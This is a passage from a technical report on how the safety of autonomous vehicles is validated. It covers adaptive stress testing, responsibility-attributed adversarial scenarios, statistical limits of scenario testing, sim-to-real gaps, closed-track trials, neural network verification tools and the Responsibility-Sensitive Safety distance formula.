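In another case, Autoware had a green light but stopped in the middle of the intersection for a car on the cross street that was facing a red light. Its prediction software didn't take traffic lights into account, a limitation already listed in the manual. Sun and colleagues describe a crash that required two rare events in a row. A driver cut in, Autoware braked to a stop and then pulled away very slowly, and the driver behind ran into it.

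### Searching for the likeliest failure

A team that only wants to find faults does not need the weights, but still benefits from knowing which failures are plausible. Any simulator can produce a crash by making a pedestrian jump in front of the car, but engineers learn little from such a crash.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that the search software controls each pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's sensor measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. At every step, the software receives a penalty that is larger for less probable actions. If a run ends without a collision,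 it receives another penalty that grows with the car's distance from the pedestrian, which guides the search toward closer encounters.

The penalty for each step is related to the logarithm of the action's probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the collision sequence with the smallest total penalty is roughly the most probable one. A sudden sprint into the road may be so improbable that the search instead returns a collision in which the pedestrian walks normally but the sensors place her half a meter too far back.

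Koren and colleagues compared two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search explores a tree of possible actions and spends more time on promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions. It found failures that were more probable than those found by tree search, and it used fewer simulator runs.

The most probable failure can still be a tiny part of the total risk. Suppose the search finds one failure sequence with a probability of one in a million, but the car would also fail in 1,000 other sequences, each with a probability of one in ten million. Together, those other sequences are 100 times as likely as the one the search found. A developer who fixed the top result and searched again would make progress, but wouldn't know how much risk remained.

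### Whether the tested car was responsible

Newer search methods train other simulated vehicles to cause crashes with the tested car, but no driver could have avoided many of these crashes. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* that a simulated crash counts as evidence against a car only if a careful driver would have avoided it.

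Their system, CARS, works as follows:

1. At each moment, a classifier scores the surrounding vehicles by how well placed they are to create a conflict, and picks one as the attacker.
2. A generative model trained on real traffic proposes several plausible ways for the attacker to move.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to approach the tested car and collide with it.
4. After a crash, the simulator replays the scene with the attacker's path unchanged and a reference driver controlling the tested car's speed. If the reference driver avoids the crash, CARS attributes it to the tested car.

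The reference driver comes from UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, which describes how a "careful and competent" human would respond. Xiao and colleagues ran CARS and three other generators on the same urban driving data. The last column of the table gives the average share of time the attacker's motion exceeded a limit on acceleration, jerk or cornering.

| Generator | Crashes the reference driver would have avoided | Infeasible motion |
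|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

By this standard, the tested car was blameless in more than nine in ten of the crashes that STRIVE produced. The published reward formula for CARS has no term for responsibility. CARS probably succeeds because it rewards a sustained approach, which gives a careful driver time to brake.

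Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends partly on the reference driver. Under two other models of careful driving, the tested car could have avoided 79.7 and 97.1 percent of the CARS crashes, and 73.8 percent were avoidable under all three models. On German roundabouts, the share under the main model fell to 57.5 percent. The reference drivers can only brake, which helps less when vehicles approach from the side. CARS also uses only one attacker at a time and includes no pedestrians or cyclists.

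A braking test may also overlook mistakes the car made earlier. In the Santa Monica crash, investigators are asking whether the Waymo should have approached the school more slowly. If a replay begins when the car is already going too fast to stop, the reference driver will crash too, and the test will classify the crash as unavoidable.

### Faults that surface every five years, or every 5,000

Many developers organize their simulations around lists of scenarios. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware this way in addition to estimating its crash rate. The test covered 14 driving skills, with 33 to 99 cases for each, and Autoware failed a skill if it had a collision in any case. It passed six skills. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, Autoware hit them in 79 percent of runs.

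That result shows a serious weakness but not how often Autoware would hit a pedestrian on the road, because the team deliberately included many high-risk cases. Autoware did pass all 36 cases in which another car cut in, but a car that failed 8 percent of such cases would still pass all 36 about one time in 20.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that scenario testing in general lacks a statistical basis. They ask when a developer may stop testing, how much risk remains at that point, whether the tests improve safety more than ordinary driving would, and how errors in the simulator affect the answers. Testing every scenario on a list doesn't answer these questions, because the list doesn't include how often each scenario occurs.

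Many software faults each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about a third, while Zhao and colleagues put it at more than 60 percent in large IBM systems. Fixing a hundred of them would prevent one failure in 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period. A search for strange scenarios could therefore lead to many repairs and leave the car almost as dangerous as before.

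Zhao and colleagues also use a simple model to compare scenario tests with random ones. Let the car have one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of all scenarios on the road. Testers who find the fault repair it perfectly. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is

q × (1 − q)^t

because (1 − q)^t is the chance that every test missed the fault. Scenario testing divides the same number of tests among n categories, with tᵢ tests in category i and a chance dᵢ that each reveals the fault. The expected failure probability is then

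q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

Whether scenario testing or random testing is more likely to find a fault depends on where the fault is. If scenario testing divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 categories, and a fault in one category causes a failure in 1 percent of that category's tests, it has a 63 percent chance of finding the fault, however common the category is. The table compares this with random testing.

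| Share of driving in the faulty category | Failures on the road | Chance that random tests find the fault | Chance that scenario tests find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million scenarios | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 scenarios | over 99.9% | 63% |

Scenario testing is far better at finding the rare fault, but more than a third of the time it misses a fault that would cause one failure per 500 scenarios. In this model, scenario testing has the advantage when the faulty category makes up less than 1/n of real driving.

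One reply is that rare faults matter more in a large fleet. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of one car's operation would appear about every 20 months in a fleet of 3,000 cars, and there may be thousands of such faults, as in Koopman's example of the heavy tail. A fault that appears once in five years of one car's operation would appear about 20 times a year in a test fleet of 100 cars, so a developer has a good chance of catching it on the road. On this view, simulation should concentrate on faults that road tests are likely to miss. This is a reason to use scenario tests to find faults, but it doesn't provide the missing estimate of remaining risk.

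Zhao and colleagues describe how scenario tests could be used to estimate the overall probability of failure. The tester would estimate the failure probability within each category, using importance sampling where failures are rare, multiply it by the category's share of real driving, and add up the results. Those shares are hard to know and change with new roads and roadworks. It is also hard to cover situations that fit no category.

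In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that predefined scenarios are not enough, and add simulated traffic in which situations occur at realistic frequencies to estimate the crash rate. They also defend testing basic skills, citing a study in which more than 90 percent of autonomous vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behavior beforehand. A test made up only of unusual situations would therefore miss most crashes. To reproduce how often each situation occurs, they use a detailed model of traffic, which for now covers one test track with six signalized intersections and three roundabouts.

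### Rerunning fatal crashes

A developer can take dangerous scenarios from records of human crashes instead of inventing them. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's system had replaced one of the drivers.

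In 52 simulations, Waymo's system replaced the driver who had started the conflict, for example by running a red light, and it avoided every crash. This is a modest achievement, because a car that obeys signals and speed limits never creates most of these conflicts. In the other 39, the system replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of these crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, which were unchanged, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind.

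The reruns address deaths directly, which Waymo's road record can't yet do, and nobody has to guess which situations are deadly. But Waymo reconstructed the crashes and ran the simulations itself, and the result depends on how accurately its simulator reproduces the car and the other driver. The reruns also include only situations in which a human driver crashed. In importance sampling terms, g is zero wherever an ADS would crash and a human wouldn't, so reconstructing more crashes can't reveal the new kinds of failure that the ADS might introduce.

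## Checks of simulators against real cars and closed-track tests

When Autoware hits a simulated pedestrian, engineers learn about its behavior on the road only if the real car would have hit a pedestrian in the same situation. Engineers call the difference between a system's behavior in a simulator and on the road the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and distinguishes two ways it can mislead a developer. A simulator that is easier than reality lets the car pass tests it would fail on the road, which creates false confidence. Faults in the simulator can also cause false alarms, and engineers then spend time on problems the real car doesn't have.

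### Sensor data, road users and vehicle dynamics

One of the three things a simulator has to get right is the sensor data. To check it, a tester can record a real street, rebuild it in the simulator, and run the same detector on both sets of images. Comparing detections is more useful than comparing pixels, because a difference that people see at once may not affect the detector, while one they can't see may change its output. For bad weather, three of the reviewed studies used chambers or test sites that produce artificial rain, fog or spray around real sensors.

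The simulator also has to reproduce how other road users behave, so testers compare simulated speeds, gaps and crash rates with recorded traffic. In the simulated traffic that Liu and colleagues used to test Autoware, each driver had a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team adjusted these chances until the mix of crashes resembled Michigan's crash records. It had no real data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. Crash rates can also match because errors cancel out, for example when simulated drivers brake too late but keep too much distance.

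The simulated car has to move like the real one. Testers drive both through the same maneuver and compare acceleration, steering and turning. At 25 miles per hour, if the simulated brakes respond a tenth of a second too early, the simulated car stops more than a meter too soon. That error doesn't affect the outcome when the car has ten meters to spare, but if the simulated car stops half a meter short of a pedestrian, the real car would hit the pedestrian.

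Validation therefore has to show which errors change a test's result, but few studies are designed to do this. Of the 235 studies, 107 measured sensor data or perception, 96 the driving system's behavior, 37 vehicle dynamics, and 34 safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 measured at least two of these, and three measured all four. Lambertghi and colleagues recommend running the same system through matched simulated and real tests, then publishing how often it passed in one and failed in the other.

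### The right output for the wrong reason

Matching outputs may still not be enough. A network might steer correctly in a simulator because of an artifact in the rendered sky, and then fail on the road, where the artifact is missing. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, therefore require that a network rely on the same parts of the scene in a real image and its synthetic counterpart. Their test works as follows:

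1. Give the same trained network a real image and a synthetic one with the same camera position and street layout.
2. For each image, search for the smallest change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount.
3. Map where those changes fall. The map shows which parts of the image the output depends on most.
4. Average both maps over a coarse grid and calculate the mean squared difference between them. A difference of zero means that the network relied on the same places to the same degree.

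The study used 96 images from the KITTI dataset and ten image generators, each of which made a synthetic version of every image. It tested three networks, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, giving 2,880 comparisons. If similar outputs implied similar reasons, pairs with closer outputs would have more similar maps, and the rank correlation between output agreement and map difference would be strongly negative. It was −0.14 for drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering, so for steering, closer outputs went with slightly larger map differences. In 426 comparisons (14.8 percent), the synthetic image scored well on appearance and output but badly on mechanism. The expected share would be 13.5 percent if the mechanism score were unrelated to the other scores.

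Weak correlations could also mean that the maps are mostly noise. To rule this out, the team trained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from the brightness of a small patch in a corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. On 60 new images, both copies agreed equally well with the original network. But the map difference was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch, and its maps concentrated on the patch. A similar experiment didn't work for the other two networks.

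"Well" and "badly" are relative to the other images in the experiment, so the 426 cases are not a count of dangerous errors. Lane-line agreement averaged only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect, and one of the paper's examples of high fidelity scored 0.20. The link between output and mechanism might be closer with better generators. The maps also depend on the method used to make them. A second method agreed closely with the first for drivable area (correlation 0.87) but barely for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11).

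Safaei and colleagues propose the test as a screen that can flag suspicious simulations but can't certify good ones. It takes only about a second per image for each network. Their experiment used single camera images from a few streets, so it doesn't show whether the mismatches would change how a car drives.

### Gaps that appear when the car drives

Accuracy along a recorded path can't establish that a simulator stays accurate when the car's own steering determines what its cameras capture next. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested three end-to-end driving models in scenes reconstructed from recordings. Along the recorded path, their predictions were about as accurate as with the original images. When one of the models, UniAD, drove the simulated car itself, its prediction error became much larger, especially further into the future.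 Some of that error probably comes from the model rather than the simulator, since small mistakes take the car into positions the model wasn't trained on.

Computing time is another source of error. A simulator can pause while the driving software calculates, but a real car keeps moving. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats such delays as a gap between simulation and reality, separate from the gaps in physics and sensing. It warns of a "performance flip," in which the system that ranks best in simulation does not rank best on the track. A developer who used the simulator to choose between two software versions would then release the worse one.

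An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if the developer has measured how its results relate to real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with paired drives, in which the same situation occurs once on the road and once in simulation. They take the average from a large number of simulated drives and correct it by the difference between real and simulated results in the pairs. If ρ is the correlation between the two, and simulated drives are plentiful, then

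real drives needed ≈ (1 − ρ²) × real drives needed without the simulator

With a correlation of 0.9, the developer needs 19 percent as many real drives, and with 0.5 it needs 75 percent. A poor simulator saves few real drives, but it doesn't bias the answer as long as the pairs represent the driving in question. The method estimates averages, such as how close the car typically comes to other vehicles, and Luo and colleagues state that rare extremes need separate work.

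### Reconstructed and generated worlds

Older simulators draw streets from 3D models, as video games do, and the images look artificial. Neural rendering instead fits a 3D scene to recordings from a real drive. *Cam2Sim* (2026) lets a tester run the same steering model on both kinds of images along a recorded route to see which produces steering closer to the original.

A reconstruction is most reliable near the path of the car that made the recording. *FlowSim* (2026) points out that if the simulated car swerves around a pedestrian, the simulator has to fill in views that no camera captured. The images may therefore be least accurate during an emergency maneuver, when accuracy matters most.

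World models are meant to overcome this. These generative models learn from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, so they can produce views and events that nobody recorded. Waymo (2026) adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate both camera and lidar data, including encounters with a tornado and an elephant. Waymo reports that its model stays realistic on routes where reconstructed scenes do not. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. It generates each new set of frames from a text description, the preceding frames, and a simple map with boxes for the road users. When simulating a single camera, it produces 68 frames per second on one processor, fast enough for a driving system to react to the images in real time.

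Generated worlds also introduce new errors, because a scene can look convincing but be wrong. If the map has a box for a pedestrian but the model draws her half a meter to the left or leaves her out, the test will record the simulator's error as a perception failure. Small errors can also accumulate, since each frame depends on earlier ones. Unusual scenes are especially hard to check. Without real lidar data from an elephant on a road, for example, nobody can tell whether the generated data are right. Waymo's announcement shows many examples but gives no measured comparison with real sensor data.

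Developers sometimes check a new simulator against an older one. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a faster way to reconstruct scenes. Its developers ran five versions of driving software through 140 scenes, six times each, and the versions ranked the same as with the slower method. This is good evidence that the faster method can replace the slower one. But if both methods distort the scene in the same way, both can give the same wrong ranking of how the versions would perform on the road.

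### The Behavioral Safety Assessment

Tests with real vehicles avoid some of these problems. Liu and colleagues designed the Behavioral Safety Assessment for independent testers who have no access to a car's software. It combines simulation with trials on the Mcity track.

It has two parts, and the simulations described earlier tested Autoware on both. The Behavioral Competency Test checks 14 driving skills, much like a driver's license exam, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in continuous traffic.

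For the first part, the team chose cases by how hard the car would have to brake. For cut-ins, it compared the braking required with that of human drivers in 11,701 recorded events. It left out trivial cases and those no human driver could have handled, and sampled the riskiest remaining cases most densely. A high-risk case requires braking as hard as in the most extreme 1 percent of the recorded events. The 14 skills have 783 cases in total, and the simulated car drove each three times.

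| System | Where | Part of the assessment | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | Simulator | Competency, 14 skills | 2,349 runs | Passed 6 skills |
| Autoware | Simulator | Driving intelligence | About 3,500 runs | About 3,010 crashes per million miles |
| Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 | Mcity track | Competency, 2 skills | 10 cases | Passed all 10 |
| Lincoln MKZ with Autoware | Mcity track with virtual traffic | Driving intelligence | Several laps | Several crashes, no rate |

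Autoware passed some skill tests by being overcautious. In 81 percent of runs, it overreacted to the car cutting in, which could cause a rear-end crash on a real road.

The team assigns 95 percent confidence to a pass, on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, it puts the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case at zero. The team's own results give reason to doubt this assumption, because Autoware's roundabout fault appeared only when the two cars were in particular relative positions.

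On the track, the Tesla faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Both stood on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla used only its own sensors and drove at about 20 miles per hour. Ten passed tests are weak evidence, since a car that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass all ten about 6 percent of the time.

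Autoware had collided in 56 and 79 percent of its simulated runs for the same two skills. That suggests the Tesla is better at them, but the team didn't run the Tesla in the simulator or test Autoware in these cases on the track. The trials therefore can't show whether the simulator predicts real test results.

The Lincoln drove on an otherwise empty track among virtual vehicles. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still collided with it virtually. Liu and colleagues found the crashes consistent with their simulations, which is some evidence that the simulator models the car's movement well enough. The result doesn't validate the sensor data or the behavior of other drivers, because the team again gave Autoware the positions of all objects directly and simulated the traffic in both tests.

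Liu and colleagues acknowledge these two gaps and describe the track trials as a demonstration limited by resources. The 14 skills don't represent all city driving, although they correspond to crash types that make up 63.3 percent of reported crashes in the surrounding county. The assessment covers only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, at speed limits up to 30 miles per hour. It checks compliance with traffic law only by testing whether the car obeys a signal.

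### The limits of staged tests

Closed-track runs test the real brakes, tires, sensors and computer together, but they are slow. If each run took ten minutes to stage and reset, the 2,349 competency runs would take 49 eight-hour days, and the developer would have to repeat them for a new software version. It makes more sense to use the track to check a sample of simulated results. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating program, combines simulated and physical tests in this way, though its procedure allows the simulation to assume perfect perception.

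Staged tests are fairly repeatable. At Mcity, satellite positioning on the car and the robots lets the tester start each run at nearly the same distance and speed, but the car may still respond differently each time. Autoware had seven collisions in 273 simulated runs of an unprotected left turn. Since it drove every case three times, and seven isn't a multiple of three, at least one case ended in a crash on some runs but not on others. A car that crashes one time in three in a given case has about a 30 percent chance of getting through three runs without a crash.

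A developer who knows the test can tune the car to pass it. The car might learn to brake for one particular dummy at one intersection. Liu and colleagues vary the traffic on every lap partly to prevent this. Testers can also keep cases secret or draw new ones each time, but cars that took different versions of the test are harder to compare.

Track tests also cover a limited variety of situations. Robots can stand in for one car or one child, but staging a busy roundabout would take dozens of them, so the team used virtual traffic for the Lincoln. Testers are also limited to the track's intersections and that day's weather.

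### Too few real events to validate against

Developers turned to simulation because they had too few real examples of rare events, but validating a simulator on those events requires real examples. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the simulator gives the wrong result in fewer than 1 percent of cases where a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at the last moment. This takes about 300 real events that all match their simulated versions. If such an event happens once in a million miles, collecting 300 takes about 300 million miles of driving, more than the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a road test.

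Pairs of real and simulated drives contain no information about how simulated crashes relate to real ones if none of the real drives includes a crash.

Staging the events on a track provides some of the missing examples, but only of situations someone has thought of, and with a dummy in place of a person. Developers can also validate the simulator's parts separately, by checking braking on wet roads, lidar in rain and the way pedestrians walk, but they then have to assume that the parts remain accurate in combination. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that they may not, because timing, feedback and related errors affect how the parts interact. Under the UN guidelines they cite, testers should justify any use of a simulator beyond the conditions in which they validated it.

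Near misses are more common than crashes, so a developer can collect them sooner and check whether the simulator reproduces them. A match supports a claim about crashes if the same models of braking, sensing and human reactions stay accurate in the last meter before impact. Drivers who panic or freeze at that point may behave in ways that don't appear in near-miss data.

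## Mathematical proof about networks and driving rules

Simulated and staged tests can only sample the situations a car may meet. A mathematical proof covers every case in a defined set, including cases that nobody has run. It requires exact descriptions of the system and the cases, and a formula that defines a correct result. Engineers have all three for some parts of an autonomous car, such as a rule for keeping a distance from the car ahead, but they don't have the formula for pedestrian detection.

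### Proving that a network's answer is stable

The property that researchers most often try to prove about an image network, f, is local robustness. They start with an image, x, for which the network gives the right answer, such as "pedestrian." The network is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. If ε is 1, each of the 12,288 values in a color image of 64 by 64 pixels can go up by one, down by one or stay the same. That makes 3^12,288 possible images, a number with more than 5,800 digits. Nobody could test them all, but a proof can cover them all by using ranges instead of single values.

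A tiny network shows how. Its only input, x, is the brightness of one patch relative to a known photograph, and it can vary from −1 to 1. Its two neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), score = 2 − a − b

The network reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5, and an engineer wants to prove that it reports one for every allowed x.

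The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives the score a lower bound of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. This bound is below 0.5, so it doesn't prove the property. The score never reaches 0 because a and b can't both be 1, but interval bounds don't account for this relationship between the two neurons.

Splitting restores it by treating the two sides of a ReLU as separate cases. If x is positive or zero, a equals x and b is 0. If x is negative, a is 0 and b equals −x. The score is between 1 and 2 in both cases, so the lowest score is exactly 1 and the proof is complete.

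One split was enough here, but each neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. In practice, the inputs to many neurons stay on one side of zero for every image in the set, and good bounds settle many of the remaining cases early.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above the line (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1, so a + b is at most 1 and the score is at least 1.

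### From Reluplex to the current tools

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced an early verification tool in *Reluplex* (2017). It searches a given set of inputs for one that leads to a forbidden output. If none exists, the property holds. The tool extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, such as an input of −2 and an output of 3. Reluplex repairs these inconsistencies during the search and splits a neuron into cases only when necessary.

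Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These networks were about ten times as large as those earlier methods could handle. They also suit proof because their five inputs describe the positions and movements of aircraft, which lets an engineer write meaningful rules. For example, a rule might require the network to advise a right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

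Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes each.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds like those above. It automatically adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds, splits neurons where necessary, and works on many cases at once on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

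The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
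| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94 percent is partly due to easy problems. Almost a third of the problems involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. It solved 91 percent of the rest.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the people who set the transformer problems had removed the easy ones.

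The traffic sign results are the closest to driving and the least encouraging. Two of the three networks classified more than 95 percent of German signs correctly. The problems tested each network on three images at five values of ε from 1 to 15, for a total of 45. No tool proved any answer stable, even at ε = 1, and in 36 of the 45 problems α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered image that changed the network's answer. Engineers can at least use such images to retrain the network.

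The competition included a version of YOLOv2, an object detector, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of its 72 problems. But this version replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network and used images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Robotaxi companies rarely publish the sizes of their networks, so any comparison with real driving systems is rough. One two-megapixel camera produces about 740 times as many pixels, and a robotaxi combines several cameras with lidar and radar.

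Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 in each pixel value. It classified 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66 percent were both correct and stable. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

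Verification tools can also be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner. It may have a better method for transformers, but the organizers marked ten of its answers to other problems as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The transformer set contains few if any false properties, so a tool that reported every property as proved would get few if any answers wrong. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

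A valid proof may not apply exactly to the program in the car, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds nearly every number. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques therefore can't rule out faults in the software itself. It provides 912 test problems for tools that check the actual code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

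### Stability is not correct perception

Even if these tools improved enough to prove a detector stable around each of a million labeled photographs, they wouldn't prove that the car detects pedestrians, because its camera will never record exactly those photographs on the road. When a person in a dark coat walking past a pale wall moves one pixel to the side, the pixel values at the edge of the coat may change by 150 or more, which puts the next frame outside the set of images the proof covers.

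A larger ε doesn't solve this. When ε reaches 128, the set around every image includes the same plain gray picture, so a network stable at that distance would have to give the same answer for all images. Even at much smaller values, the set includes images in which the person has faded into the background, and no formula determines when "pedestrian" stops being the right answer.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* (2021) that developers use machine learning for perception because they have no formula that gives the right answer for any image. A proof of local robustness takes the right answer for one image from a human label and extends it to nearby images. If the label is wrong, the proof shows only that the network makes the same mistake on all of them. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues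 deliberately write of proving "properties" of networks rather than "specifications."

Some researchers have tried to define sets of images that correspond to real changes in a scene. One set of competition problems covers small movements of a camera in a room, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 problems. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter, a distance that a car at 25 miles per hour travels in about a millionth of a second.

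Another set of problems uses one network that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance, which is much closer to what a car needs. α,β-CROWN proved it in 8 of the 21 problems and refuted it in 12. But the proofs cover only pictures the first network can draw, so an engineer would have to show that these represent real roads, as with any simulator.

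### Measuring perception errors and proving the rest

An engineer can avoid writing a formula for pixels by measuring how often perception is wrong and proving that the rest of the system can tolerate those errors. Earlier work on "perception contracts" assumed a fixed limit on the errors, but a change of surroundings can break it. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a guarantee that weakens gradually instead. Their method has three steps:

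1. Run the system in a known environment and record its true position alongside the position that the vision network estimates. For each true position, calculate a range for the probability of each estimate. For example, the network might place the vehicle in the correct grid cell between 90 and 96 percent of the time.
2. Use a model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of states, to find the worst outcome that these ranges allow. This gives a minimum probability that the system is safe, such as 99 percent.
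3. Collect data in the new environment and estimate the chance that its probabilities also fall within the ranges.

If that chance is 90 percent, the engineer can be 90 percent confident that the system has at least a 99 percent probability of being safe in the new environment. This confidence falls as the new environment differs more from the old one. Wider ranges would raise the confidence but lower the 99 percent figure, because they allow worse perception.

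Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial waypoint-following task and on "mountain car," a simple simulation in which a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The method could tell familiar environments from changed ones. Both tasks are far simpler than driving on a city street, where engineers would also need to know the true position of every relevant road user.

The method also draws new random conditions at every step, which could make its results too optimistic for driving. If a car misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 1 in 8,000. If the misses share a cause, such as the pedestrian's dark coat, the probability could be close to 1 in 20.

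### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Exact requirements are easier to write for a planner than for perception, because a planner works with positions and speeds. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a set of such requirements, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as an alternative to judging safety by mileage. RSS expresses five rules as formulas: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

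RSS is meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by other vehicles can't stop one of them from hitting it.

For the first rule, the rear car must be able to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The smallest safe gap is

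d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during the response time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (45 miles per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car speeds up to 21 meters per second and covers 10.25 meters before it starts to brake. It then needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 meters, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 meters. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters, which is about two seconds of driving at 20 meters per second.

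The proof that this works is by induction over time. At the start, the gap is safe. If it later becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within ρ and brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The definition of d ensures that the rear car can't hit the front car during that time. If it stops, it must not move again until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe.

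A car using RSS can apply the rules to each nearby vehicle separately and follow the strictest result, so it doesn't have to analyze every combination of vehicles. The proof also doesn't depend on how the planner works, so a developer can retrain the planner without redoing the proof, as long as something enforces the rules.

Each number in the formula is also an assumption, however. The table changes one at a time.

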